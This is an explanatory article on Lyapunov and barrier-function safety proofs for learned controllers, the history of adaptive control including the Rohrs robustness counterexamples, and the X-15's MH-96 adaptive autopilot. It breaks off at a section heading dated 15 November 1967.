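# Lyapunov and stochastic control methods in the safety assurance of learned systems

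## What do Lyapunov functions and barrier functions prove?

Engineers use Lyapunov methods to prove how a changing system will behave without solving its equations of motion. They look for a function that gives each state of the system a single number, somewhat like stored energy, and show that this number must keep falling. If it does, the system settles down. Related methods can prove that a system never enters a forbidden region, or that a system affected by chance stays within limits with high probability. Control engineers have long used such proofs for machines, and over roughly the past decade researchers have extended them to *learned* systems, which are controllers, usually neural networks, that a computer has fitted to data and whose behaviour nobody can establish by reading the code.

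The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the idea in his 1892 doctoral thesis. He was interested in rotating fluid masses in astronomy, and engineers took little notice for decades. During the Cold War, they found that the method could handle aerospace guidance systems that were too strongly nonlinear for other tools.

Engineers call a function of this kind a *certificate* because its properties, once checked, prove stability or safety. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the three common kinds: Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics.

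### A cart on a track

A one-kilogram cart sits on a straight track, with a motor that can push it either way. Its position p is measured in metres from a target at p = 0, and a wall stands at p = 1. The cart's *state* is its position and velocity v, which together determine how it moves under a given force. Velocity is included because a cart that crosses the target at speed will not stay there. The *dynamics* are the rules by which the state changes, dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, where the *input* u is the motor's force.

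A *controller* is a rule that turns the measured state into an input. The cart's controller is u = −p − 0.4v, which pulls the cart back like a spring and resists its motion like a weak damper. The cart and this controller form the *closed loop*, with dv/dt = −p − 0.4v. Any other force on the cart, such as from a gust or a slope in the track, is a *disturbance*.

### Lyapunov's conditions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state x. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the closed-loop system evolves. In continuous time, the last condition is dV/dt ≤ 0, where dV/dt is the gradient of V multiplied by the dynamics. In discrete time, it is V(x(t+1)) ≤ V(x(t)). An engineer can check either condition state by state without computing a trajectory.

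Because V never rises, a state that starts in the set where V is at most c stays in that set. Such a set is called *forward invariant*. As c decreases, the set shrinks toward the target, so a state that starts close enough to the target stays within any chosen distance of it. This property is *stability* in Lyapunov's sense. It is weak because it doesn't require the state to settle at the target. For example, a frictionless pendulum is stable around its lowest point even though it swings forever.

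If V falls strictly everywhere except at the target, the state also converges to the target. V keeps decreasing but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. Suppose that limit were positive. The state would then stay between two positive levels of V, on a closed and bounded set where V falls at some minimum rate, so V would drop below its limit in finite time, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and the target is *asymptotically stable*. *Exponential stability* also bounds the speed of convergence by requiring the distance to the target to stay below C·e^(−λt) times its starting value, for some constants C ≥ 1 and λ > 0. The usual test, which Dawson and colleagues give, is that V lies between two positive multiples of some power of the distance and falls at least as fast as a third positive multiple of that power.

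The cart shows how much a proof depends on the choice of function. Its energy, V = ½(p² + v²), changes at the rate −0.4v². This rate is never positive, so the target is stable. But it is zero whenever the cart is momentarily at rest, so this V proves that the cart converges to the target only when combined with the fact that the cart cannot stay at rest anywhere else. For the same cart and controller, the less obvious function V = 1.08p² + 0.4pv + v² decreases at a rate of exactly 0.4(p² + v²), which proves exponential stability without a further argument. A function that fails the test therefore does not show that the system is unstable. Someone has to look for a better function, and for most nonlinear systems there is no general method for finding one.

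Many systems return to their target only if they start near it. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the function V = x²/2 falls when |x| < 1 and rises when |x| > 1, so a state that starts at 0.9 decays to zero and one that starts at 1.1 grows without bound. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system is sure to reach its target. In more than one dimension, checking that V falls throughout a box does not prove that the whole box belongs to this region, because a trajectory may leave through a side while V is still falling and reach unchecked states. The proof covers the largest bounded set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box. Dawson and colleagues state the theorem with the whole domain as the region of attraction, which is right only if the domain is itself such a set or the state cannot leave it for some other reason.

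### Disturbances

A real cart never comes exactly to rest at its target, because something is always pushing it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the state is a single number x and that at every tick the controller removes a fifth of the remaining distance while a disturbance adds at most 0.1:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ 0.1.

Then |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.8|x(t)| + 0.1. Applying this t times gives

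|x(t)| ≤ 0.8^t · |x(0)| + 0.1 · (1 − 0.8^t)/(1 − 0.8).

The first term tends to 0 and the second to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If the state starts at 2, the bound is 0.66 after ten ticks and 0.52 after twenty. A state that starts within 0.5 stays within 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. No smaller limit can be proved, because a constant push of 0.1 brings the state arbitrarily close to 0.5.

*Input-to-state stability* means that a system's deviation from its desired state is at most the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting state and decays to zero, and one that depends only on the size of the disturbance. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) proves this bound for a wide class of nonlinear systems. It applies the bound to neural networks by treating the difference between the trained network's output and the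 ideal controller's as another disturbance. The final tracking error is then at most proportional to the learning error. This result requires a bound on the learning error at every state the system can reach, which a small average error on the training data does not provide.

The argument also does not cover a push that grows with the state. If the model leaves out an effect of size 0.3x, the true rule is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), and the state grows without bound even though the proof is correct for the model. Control engineers call such omissions *unmodelled dynamics*.

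### Contraction

Two copies of the system x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + d(t), started at different points and given the same pushes, draw together by a fifth at every tick, because d cancels out of their difference. A system is *contracting* if neighbouring trajectories approach each other exponentially in this way. The certificate is a *contraction metric*, a positive definite matrix M(x, t) that defines the squared distance δxᵀMδx between neighbouring states x and x + δx. With J for the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics, the condition is that

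dM/dt + MJ + JᵀM ≤ −2αM

as an inequality between matrices, at every state and time, for some rate α > 0. Tsukamoto and colleagues stress the practical gain: a Lyapunov function may have any shape at all, whereas here the search is for a matrix, and the condition is linear in it.

Contraction does not require a resting point. The system dx/dt = −x + e^t, for example, contracts at rate 1, yet all its solutions grow without limit. Contraction is therefore useful for a robot that must follow a moving reference. For linear systems, a quadratic Lyapunov function also serves as a contraction metric, and the cart's function gives a rate of about 0.16. This metric implies that a disturbing force of at most 0.1 newtons moves the cart no more than 0.76 metres in the long run. The largest displacement such a force can actually cause, even if it pushes in time with the swing, is about 0.32 metres. Guarantees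 of this kind are true, but they are often much more pessimistic than the system's actual behaviour.

### Stable is not the same as safe

If the cart is released from rest at p = −2, it rolls towards the target, overshoots, and hits the wall. Without the wall, it would turn back at p = 1.05, five centimetres past the wall's surface. The closed loop is exponentially stable, and V decreases until the impact. Stability concerns where the system ends up, so it does not rule out unsafe states on the way there.

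*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the distinction between safety and liveness to computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced safety in 1977 in work on the correctness of programs. Safety means that bad things never happen, and *liveness* means that good things eventually happen. Asymptotic stability is a liveness property, while safety corresponds to forward invariance, which means that a state that starts in the safe set stays in it. Neither property implies the other. For example, a cart that stands still at p = 0.5 with its motor off is safe but never reaches its target.

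A Lyapunov function can prove safety if one of its level sets lies inside the safe set. The cart's energy proves safety for every start with p² + v² ≤ 1. But this method is stricter than necessary, because it also forbids the state from leaving any smaller level set. A cart released from rest at p = −1.8 turns back at p = 0.95 without hitting anything, but its energy does not prove that start safe.

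### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h meets only the conditions needed for safety. It is non-negative on the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. (Some papers, including work by Dawson and colleagues, use the opposite sign; here h ≥ 0 always means safe.) Mitio Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the edge, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of that edge. His theorem gives designers little guidance for the interior. Early barrier certificates from the 2000s required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so a cart could never move closer to the wall.

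Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, put a milder condition in its place:

dh/dt ≥ −γh, for some γ > 0,

or, more generally, dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for a strictly increasing function α with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h may fall fast; close to it, only slowly; on it, not at all. The condition gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), which stays positive if it starts positive. For a closed and bounded safe set with a regular edge the general condition is also necessary, so a designer who adopts it gives away nothing. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, build the theory on this comparison over the whole domain and can then do without the regularity assumption.

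Outside the safe set, h is negative, so the same inequality forces it to rise and the state moves back toward the set. This matters because noise will sometimes push a system outside it. Under a persistent disturbance, the safe set itself may not stay invariant, but *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a somewhat larger set does.

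### Choosing the input: control functions and the safety filter

To design a controller rather than verify a given one, engineers ask whether a suitable input exists at each state. A *control Lyapunov function* is a function V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, such that at every state other than the target, some permitted input makes V decrease. Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag developed the theory in the 1980s and 1990s. A *control barrier function* is a function h such that at every state, some permitted input satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h). For dynamics of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, which describe many machines, both conditions are linear inequalities in the input u.

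This makes a *safety filter* cheap to compute. Some other controller, possibly a neural network about which nobody has proved anything, proposes an input u_nom. The filter then solves

minimise |u − u_nom|² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x),

a *quadratic program*, meaning a quadratic cost under linear constraints, which a computer can solve many times a second. If the proposal already satisfies the constraint it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the nearest input that does.

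Suppose a point moves with velocity dx/dt = u, where u is the input, and must keep x ≤ 1. Let h = 1 − x and γ = 2. The constraint dh/dt ≥ −γh then becomes a speed limit, u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.9 the limit is 0.2, so the filter cuts a proposed u = 1 to 0.2. At x = 0.4 the limit is 1.2, so the same proposal passes. If the proposal stays at 1, the point moves at full speed until x = 0.5, and from then on the gap to the edge shrinks as 0.5·e^(−2t) and never closes. The designer chooses γ. With γ = 10 the filter would not intervene before x = 0.9, but would then have to slow the point much more abruptly. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) also uses this linear form with a single gain, which remains common.

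With a steady wind that adds at most 0.1 to the velocity, the same filter guarantees only h ≥ −0.05, that is, x ≤ 1.05. This is the enlarged set from the robustness result. A designer who knows the strength of the wind can move the limit inward to compensate.

The cart with a motor force is harder. There h = 1 − p gives dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the force, so the choice of force cannot affect whether the constraint holds at that instant. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out this limitation and refers to barrier functions that use higher derivatives of h. Another remedy, described by Ames and colleagues in their 2019 overview, is to choose an evasive manoeuvre and define h as the smallest margin the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre now. If the cart can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it needs v²/2 metres to stop from speed v towards the wall,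 so h = 1 − p − v²/2. At p = 0.9 and v = 1 m/s, h = −0.4. The cart has not yet hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the collision. The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states that look acceptable, by an amount that depends on the limits on the input.

If the designer ignores those limits, the filter's optimization problem may have no solution when the filter must intervene. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that rule this out over a region, for linear systems with linear safety limits. The problem is much less settled for nonlinear systems.

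A filter can also undo the stability of the controller it modifies. Ames and colleagues proposed in 2016 to combine both goals in one quadratic program, with the barrier condition as a hard constraint and the Lyapunov condition as a soft constraint whose violation is penalised. The program therefore always puts safety before progress, which sometimes stops progress altogether. For example, a robot directly facing an obstacle may find no safe direction that brings it closer to its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts with controllers that reach the target from any starting point and characterises what can go wrong when a filter is added, including resting points away from the target, endless cycles and trajectories that grow without bound.

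### Four questions to put to any proof

A statement such as "the controller has a stability proof" leaves out most of what a user needs to know, starting with which property the engineers proved. Stability, safety, contraction and a bounded response to disturbances are different properties, and for random systems the claim is usually about a probability or an average.

The safety proof depends on the model. The filter above is safe if the point obeys dx/dt = u exactly and the filter updates its input continuously. If the computer updates the input only once a second, a velocity of 0.2 carries the point from 0.9 to 1.1, past the edge, even though the algebra is correct.

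*Over which states?* The guarantee for dx/dt = −x + x³ holds for |x| < 1 and is worthless at 1.1.

For a cart, a few lines of algebra check the condition at every state at once. Nobody can do this by hand when the controller or the certificate is a neural network. Testing the condition at a million sampled states leaves the states between them unchecked. One can instead run a *verifier*, a program that either proves the condition over a whole region or returns a state where it may fail.

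## Why did adaptive controllers with stability proofs go unstable?

An engineer can fix the coefficients of the cart's controller in advance because the cart's mass stays at one kilogram. But how strongly an aircraft responds to its control surfaces depends on its speed and altitude, so one set of coefficients rarely suits the whole range. From the 1950s, engineers therefore built autopilots that changed their own coefficients in flight, including one for the X-15 rocket plane.

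*Adaptive control* was the earliest form of learning inside a closed loop. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) cites a 1957 definition of an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. In his lecture slides *Adaptive Control* (2018), the control theorist Karl Johan Åström recalls a "brave era" when engineers hacked a system together and flew it without analysis. By 1980 the field had stability proofs. Two years later, a group at MIT showed that the controllers those proofs covered could go unstable under conditions that every real machine meets.

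### The MIT rule

In 1958 Whitaker and his colleagues published what engineers came to call the *MIT rule*. A *reference model*, a simple system that behaves as the designer would like the aircraft to behave, receives the pilot's command and produces a desired output. The error e is the difference between the output of the *plant*, which is the engineers' word for the machine under control, and this desired output. The rule adjusts a controller parameter θ by

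dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ,

where the *adaptation gain* γ > 0 sets the speed of learning. This is gradient descent on e²/2, the same idea that now trains neural networks, running while the machine operates.

Gradient descent assumes that the error responds at once to the parameter. Suppose that θ multiplies a constant signal of size φ and that its correct value is θ*, so that e = φ(θ − θ*). The rule then gives dθ/dt = −γφ²(θ − θ*), and θ converges. If the plant takes τ seconds to respond, the error reflects the parameter as it was τ seconds ago:

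dθ/dt = −γφ²(θ(t − τ) − θ*).

Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that engineers soon found the MIT rule could go unstable when there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. With a lag, the rule keeps correcting an error it has already removed, so the parameter overshoots. It converges only if γφ²τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57, where γ is the adaptation gain, φ is the signal and τ is the lag. When all three equal 1, the loop settles. Doubling the signal raises the product to 4, and the oscillations grow without limit, so a controller that passed its tests with small commands can fail with a large one.

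### A proof for one unknown number

During the 1960s, several researchers, including Parks and Monopoli, reversed the order of design by choosing a Lyapunov function first and then picking the update rule that made it decrease.

The simplest case has one unknown number. The plant is dy/dt = ay + u, where nobody knows a. If a is positive, the plant runs away unless the controller acts. The controller is u = −ky, and its gain k grows as long as there is any output left to suppress:

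dk/dt = γy².

For the certificate, take any number k* greater than a and let

V = y²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

The first term changes at the rate y·dy/dt = (a − k)y². The second changes at the rate (k − k*)/γ · γy² = (k − k*)y². In the sum, k cancels:

dV/dt = −(k* − a)y².

V never increases, so y and k both stay bounded. V can fall by at most its starting value, so the integral of y² over all time is finite. Because dy/dt is also bounded, y cannot keep returning in ever narrower spikes, so it must tend to zero. The proof requires only that some sufficiently high gain exists, so the designer does not need to know a or k*.

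The proof says much less about k. Dividing one equation by the other shows that y² + (k − a)²/γ stays constant, so the system moves along an ellipse and the gain ends at

a + √((k(0) − a)² + γy(0)²).

With a = 1, γ = 1 and k starting at 0, the gain ends at 2.41 if y starts at 1 and at 2.00 if y starts at 0.1. The plant is the same in both cases, so the final gain does not measure it. The ellipse also gives the largest value y reaches. If y starts at 0.1, it climbs to about 1.0 before the controller brings it back down, and reducing γ to 0.1 raises that peak to 3.2.

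### Many unknowns

*Model reference adaptive control* extends this argument to plants with many states. The plant is dx/dt = Ax + bu with A and b unknown, and the reference model is dx_m/dt = A_m·x_m + b_m·r, where r is the command. The controller is u = θᵀx + κr, with adjustable gains θ and κ. With e = x − x_m, and a matrix P that makes eᵀPe a Lyapunov function for the reference model, the rules are

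dθ/dt = −Γ(eᵀPb_m)x and dκ/dt = −γ(eᵀPb_m)r.

Annaswamy and Fradkov give the proof, in which V is the sum of eᵀPe and suitably weighted squares of the parameter errors. The terms in dV/dt that contain the unknown parameter errors cancel, leaving dV/dt = −eᵀQe for a positive definite matrix Q. The tracking error therefore tends to zero. The proof assumes that some fixed gains, possibly unknown, would make the plant match the reference model exactly. It also assumes that the designer knows the sign of the input's effect, which the rules above take as positive.

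In parallel, Åström and Björn Wittenmark developed the *self-tuning regulator* for noisy processes in discrete time. At each time step, it re-estimates the coefficients of a model from past inputs and outputs, then applies the controller that would minimise the variance of the output if the estimates were correct.

In either design the parameters reach their correct values only if the data contain enough information. The condition is *persistent excitation*. The vector φ of signals that multiply the unknown parameters must satisfy

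∫ φφᵀ dt ≥ αI over every time window of some fixed length,

for some α > 0, which means that φ keeps exploring every direction. In the scalar example φ is just y, and y dies away. This is typical, because good control removes the variation that learning needs. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes make the same point about a controller that holds a plant at a set point. In 1960 Feldbaum had already described the dilemma under the name *dual control*: an ideal input would both probe the plant and keep it steady, and the two aims conflict.

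### What the proofs left out

In their 1982 conference paper *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein examined a wide class of these algorithms, including model reference controllers and self-tuning regulators. They concluded that none can be used with confidence in a practical design, because instability will set in with high probability.

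All the proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the plant's structure. A linear plant has a *transfer function*, a ratio of two polynomials in a variable s that describes its response to sinusoids. The roots of the denominator are its *poles* and those of the numerator its *zeros*. The designer had to know the number of poles minus the number of zeros, and an upper bound on the number of poles. In discrete time, the plant's delay had to be an exact, known number of ticks. Designers don't have this knowledge of real machines, because every structure bends and every motor lags, and each such effect adds poles at high frequency.

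The assumption matters because an adaptive law depends on the relative timing of two signals. It multiplies the error by another signal from the loop and accumulates the product. A linear plant keeps a sinusoid's frequency but shifts it by some angle, its *phase*. When two sinusoids of the same frequency differ in phase by an angle ψ, the average of their product is proportional to cos ψ, so the law adjusts in the wrong direction on average once ψ exceeds 90°. The proofs required an error transfer function whose phase stays within 90° of zero at every frequency, a property called *positive realness*. The MIT rule's trouble with delay is a special case of this problem, which Lyapunov design had removed only for plants that satisfy the assumption.

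The fuller account is a report of the following year, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Its central theorem concerns *infinite gain*. If the error is a·sin(ωt + ψ) and the signal that multiplies it is b + c·sin(ωt), their accumulated product contains the term

½ac·cos ψ · t,

which grows for as long as the sinusoids last. The ratio of output size to input size therefore has no upper limit. The report proves this for the path from the error to the parameters and for the path from the error to the plant's input. By itself this is not fatal. An ordinary integrator has infinite gain too, and most industrial controllers contain one. The older proofs could tolerate infinite gain because positive realness does not depend on size. Once unmodelled dynamics destroy positive realness, nothing else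 in those proofs limits the growth.

Rohrs and colleagues describe two ways this can lead to instability, using arguments they call somewhat heuristic. At a frequency where the controlled plant shifts the phase by 180°, feedback that should oppose the sinusoid reinforces it, and the adaptive path amplifies it more and more until the loop becomes unstable. At any other frequency, a persistent error makes the parameters drift until the controller's gain is too high for the real plant. A persistent disturbance is enough to cause such an error. Disturbances can therefore determine whether an adaptive loop is stable, because the loop is nonlinear, whereas they have no effect on the stability of a linear loop with fixed coefficients.

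### The simulations

The test plant was

458/((s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229)).

The designer's model included only the slow part, 2/(s + 1). The neglected factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), is well damped and about fifteen times faster, so an engineer would normally leave it out. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). The feedback gain k started at 0.65, the command gain κ at 1.14, and the adaptation gains were 1.

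| Command | Disturbance on the measured output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seemed to settle, gain drifted, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | output settled for a long time, then unstable |

A hand calculation explains the special frequency. With u = −ky, the poles of the closed loop are the roots of

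s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

A cubic with positive coefficients is stable exactly when the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the last one. Here 31 × 259 = 8029, so the loop is stable while 229 + 458k < 8029, or k < 17.0. At that limit it oscillates at √259, or 16.1 radians per second. The first-order model has no such limit. The proof needs only some sufficiently high gain, but too high a gain makes the loop with the real plant unstable.

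The last run in the table shows the drift most plainly. With the command at zero, the algorithm is the scalar law from above with γ = 1. A constant disturbance d leaves a measured output of d/(1 + 2k), which is small but never zero, so

dk/dt = d²/(1 + 2k)².

The gain k rises more and more slowly but never stops rising. Solving the equation shows that (1 + 2k)³ grows by 6d² every second, so for d = 3 the gain takes about 13 minutes to climb from 0.65 to 17.0. Meanwhile, the measured output shrinks, so the controller appears to be improving. Then the oscillation begins, y² grows, and k rises faster. It cannot fall, because dk/dt is never negative.

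A constant command provides too little information to determine both gains, because the plant settles at the right output whenever κ = k + 0.5. Both k = 0.65 with κ = 1.15 and k = 17 with κ = 17.5 satisfy this condition. The gains can drift along this line without producing a steady error that would correct them.

When the command itself oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, Rohrs and colleagues note that the loop became unstable while its parameters were still well inside the range that is safe for a fixed controller. An engineer who monitored only those parameters would have seen no warning.

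The 1982 paper reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. The 1983 report acknowledges errors in those simulations, and its corrected runs use a disturbance at least a quarter the size of the command. The report still maintains that any persistent disturbance, however small, will eventually cause instability. That agrees with the drift equation, but a disturbance ten times smaller takes a hundred times longer, so a constant offset of 0.003 would take about 25 years. Instability comes sooner when the neglected dynamics tolerate less gain. With neglected poles given by 100/(s² + 8s + 100), a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t destabilised the loop in roughly the same time as the larger one had before. If those poles follow the same slow part, 2/(s + 1), the gain limit falls from 17.0 to about 4.4.

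Filtering, the obvious remedy, had already been proposed. According to Rohrs and colleagues, a low-pass filter on the plant's output does not solve the basic problem, and one on the error only moves the dangerous input to a lower frequency.

### Bursting

In the scalar law the gain only rises, so a loop that goes unstable stays unstable. Many adaptive controllers have parameters that can move both ways, and their loops can behave well for a long time, oscillate violently, and then calm down again. Engineers call this *bursting*. While the plant is quiet, the data contain little information about it, so noise and small disturbances make the parameters drift. Eventually the parameters reach values that make the loop unstable. The resulting oscillation provides enough information for the parameters to return to sensible values, and the loop settles. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*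 treats deterministic mechanisms separately from those that depend on noise. A short test is unlikely to reveal either kind of bursting.

### The repairs

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the repairs into those that change the adaptive law and those that keep it but require persistently exciting commands. Both have a more modest aim than before, which is to keep all signals bounded and errors proportional to the disturbances and modelling errors.

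A *dead zone* switches learning off when the error is below some threshold, because such an error is probably just disturbance. In the run with d = 3, a threshold of 0.3 would stop the drift at k = 4.5, but a threshold of 0.05 would stop it only at k = 29.5, which is far too late. The designer therefore needs a bound on the disturbance and a rough idea of how much gain the real plant can tolerate. The drawback is that errors inside the zone remain permanently.

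*Leakage* pulls the parameter back towards zero, or towards some prior guess:

dk/dt = γy² − σk, with σ > 0.

For the first-order plant this gives

dV/dt ≤ −(k* − a)y² − σ(k − k*)²/(2γ) + σk*²/(2γ).

V must fall whenever y or k is large, so both stay bounded, even under bounded disturbances. In Rohrs's example with d = 3, σ = 0.01 holds the gain near 5.8. With σ = 0.0001, the gain would stop drifting only near 28, and the loop goes unstable long before the gain gets there. The method resembles the regularisation that machine learning uses to keep a network's weights small.

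Leakage also gives up the original law's ability to bring y to zero when there is no disturbance. For example, with a = 1, γ = 1, σ = 0.01, no disturbance, and y starting at 1 and k at 0, the gain rises to about 2.4 and y practically vanishes. Because y is then too small to offset the leakage, the gain decays, and after about a minute and a half it drops below 1, where the plant is unstable. At first y is too small for its growth to be visible, but about two minutes later it jumps to 0.7, and the gain recovers. Smaller bursts follow, and y finally settles at 0.1.

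With *projection*, the designer sets limits on the parameters in advance and blocks any update that would carry a parameter past them. If the limits enclose a value of k* that works, the original Lyapunov argument still holds and y still tends to zero in the ideal case. A cap of 10 would have prevented the drift in Rohrs's example. But the designer must know the plant well enough to choose the cap, and every gain below it must be safe for the real machine. A cap would also do little to prevent the runaway at 16.1 radians per second, which happened while the gains were still in the safe range.

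*Normalisation* deals with the effect that made the delayed MIT rule fail for large signals. Dividing the update by 1 + y² gives dk/dt = γy²/(1 + y²), so the gain cannot change faster than γ, however large the signal. Normalisation does not stop drift, since a small persistent error still pushes k upward at nearly the old rate. It can also make adaptation too slow when the signal is growing quickly. For the unstable plant with a = 1, γ = 0.1, k starting at 0 and y at 0.1, normalisation raises the peak in y from 3.2 to about 150.

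Persistent excitation addresses the cause of the drift. If the signals keep varying in every direction, the ideal adaptive system becomes exponentially stable, so it can tolerate some disturbance and modelling error. But this requires continually perturbing the plant, which may be unwelcome in a passenger vehicle or on a production line. The tolerance may also be tiny, as the Rohrs group stressed in its reply to its critics.

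### The argument over the counterexamples

The paper caused years of discussion before a journal printed it, and the editor placed a commentary by Åström after it. The journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, narrows the earlier verdict to the algorithms "as they are presented in the literature" and calls for work on how the adaptive systems then in use differed from the theoretical ones.

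According to the journal version, sufficient excitation may overcome some of the problems but is not a cure-all. The sinusoids that destabilised the simulations were exciting in the usual sense. The loop needs enough low-frequency excitation to outweigh the harmful kind.

*On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) gives a precise condition for stability when parameters adapt slowly. It cites Åström's response to the dispute, *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983), as one origin of its approach, which averages the slow movement of the parameters over the fast oscillation of the signals. A sinusoid helps learning at frequencies where the real part of the error transfer function H(s) is positive and harms it where the real part is negative. Slow adaptation is stable if the helpful signal energy, weighted by H, exceeds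 the harmful energy in every parameter direction. Otherwise the parameters can drift away even with persistent excitation and an arbitrarily small adaptation gain.

For Rohrs's plant at its initial gains, the real part is positive only below about 4.1 radians per second. The old theory required it to be positive at every frequency, which no real plant achieves. The new criterion requires this only at the frequencies where the signals have their energy, which a designer can influence. The criterion covers only slow adaptation of a stable plant, near a solution whose signals are already bounded. It also does not account for every case in the table, since the command at 8 radians per second had most of its energy in the harmful range and Rohrs and colleagues saw no instability.

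Others objected that the examples broke rules that any practising designer would follow. The objection has some merit. The reference model responds well only up to about 3 radians per second, but one of the commands oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, a frequency at which the controlled plant passes about 7% of the amplitude. The runs with a constant command adjust two parameters using information that can determine only one, and nothing limits the gain. Rohrs and colleagues concede that a designer can restrict the commands. The objection is much weaker against the last three runs in the table, because nobody can restrict the disturbances. The rules were also missing from the conditions of the theorems, where someone relying on a global stability proof would have looked for them.

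The two sides soon worked together when Rohrs and Stein joined Åström in writing *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985). Athans remained unconvinced that anyone had solved the general problem. Two decades later, in *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control*, Fekri, Athans and Pascoal (2006) judged that averaging had only partly overcome the difficulties and that the field still had no generally accepted design method. They also complained that most of the theory assumed the unknown parameters were constant, although the reason to adapt is that parameters change. They proposed starting with the best fixed controller for the whole range of plants, computing how much better a controller could do if it knew the parameters exactly, and adapting only if the difference justified the added complexity.

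## What happened when adaptive and learning controllers were flown?

An adaptive controller flew 65 times on the X-15 rocket plane and contributed to the death of a pilot, years before Rohrs and his colleagues ran their simulations. Aviation has the longest field record of controllers that change while in use, and the X-15 was their hardest test. The plane dropped from a B-52 at about 45,000 feet, climbed out of the usable atmosphere and glided home. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect at the top, but a minute or two later, on the way down, the same deflection could turn the aircraft violently.

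### How the MH-96 chose its gain

NASA and the Air Force operated three X-15s. Two had conventional fixed-gain control systems, and the third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive system made by Honeywell.

The pilot's command passed through a reference model, which responded with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The MH-96 subtracted the aircraft's rotation rate from the model's, multiplied the difference by a gain K and moved the tail accordingly. If each unit of the resulting signal produces a steady rotation rate of G, the aircraft rotates at KG/(1 + KG) times the model's rate. With KG = 9, that is 90%. If thinner air halves G, it is still 82%. A high gain therefore makes changes in the aircraft less noticeable to the pilot, but too high a gain makes the loop oscillate because the actuators lag.

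The MH-96 was designed to raise its gain until a slight oscillation began, then hold the gain at that level. Thompson and Welsh describe the mechanism in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the actuator loop would oscillate, and a circuit measured their amplitude. A motor turned the gain down when the amplitude exceeded a fixed reference and up when it fell short. The gain would then follow the effectiveness of the tail without any measurement of speed or air density.

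No Lyapunov function stood behind this design. Its safety depended on the gain changer recognising an oscillation whenever there was one.

### The test record

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights of the MH-96 adaptive controller, which began in December 1961 and reached altitudes of up to 108 kilometres. Only two persistent failures affected the controller's performance, and the pilot noticed one of them. Technicians found eight other failed components on the ground. Pilots clearly preferred the MH-96 outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where its high gain damped the aircraft's swings before it reached denser air. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the X-15 flyable even when engineers reversed the sign of the aircraft's natural stability.

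In the other phases of flight, pilots rated the two systems about equally. Thompson, who had flown the X-15, and Welsh concluded that adaptation did not substantially improve handling, since fixed gains had been satisfactory beyond Mach 6.

The gain was rarely at the value the theory predicted. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain some signal at the filter's frequency, so they drove the gain down. This usually did little harm, because the aircraft was flyable even at the minimum gain.

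Excessive gain was far more dangerous. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain kept rising. The tail surfaces could then reach their top speed of 26 degrees per second and fall behind their commands. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up all their available movement. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

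### 15 November 1967

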